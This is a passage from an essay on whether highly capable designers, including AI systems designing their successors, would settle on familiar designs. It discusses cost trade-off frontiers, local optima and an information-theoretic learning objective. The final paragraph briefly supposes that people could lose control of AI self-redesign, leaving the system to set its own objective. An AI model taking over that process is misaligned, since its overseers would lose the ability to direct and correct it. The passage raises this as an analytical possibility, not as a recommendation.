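| B | 3 | 3 | 33 | 6 | 33 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 101 | 11 | 20 |

A perfect designer would choose A, B or C according to the prices. An observer who knew the prices could predict the choice exactly, while one who didn't could only narrow it to those three. Greater skill makes a designer more predictable only to people who know its goal. A real frontier also involves many more measures, including memory, training data, reliability and the effort of finding the design. New hardware, such as practical reversible computers, would move the frontier.

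Dolgikh (2024), in *Efficient Complexity*, writes this kind of problem in mathematical form. In simplified notation, a natural learner tries to

maximize I(environment; internal state), subject to memory ≤ M and energy ≤ E,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the learner's internal state reveals about its surroundings. Dolgikh uses this framework to explain why groups of small, simple units, as in neural networks, are effective in both brains and machines. That supports the reply, but two features of the framework limit the support.

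A solution may be only a local optimum, which is better than every nearby design but may be worse than a distant one. Two learners with the same objective and limits can therefore settle on different designs. A more capable designer could move past a local optimum where evolution or human engineers had stopped, and might reach an unfamiliar design. Dolgikh also asks for architectures that can change in small steps, as natural ones must. Neural networks may owe part of their success to this flexibility, which would matter less to a designer who could start afresh.

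The other is that the framework gives no answer without an objective. For an animal, Dolgikh takes this to be an internal state that tracks the environment well enough to guide successful action. For an AI system that designs its successors, the objective would come from the company that runs it, or from the system itself if people lost control of the process. A company serving millions of customers would value speed differently from a laboratory that wanted one very fast researcher. If the system also had to let people inspect its successors, being hard to understand would count against a design, and its designs might stay recognizable even where physics allowed stranger ones.
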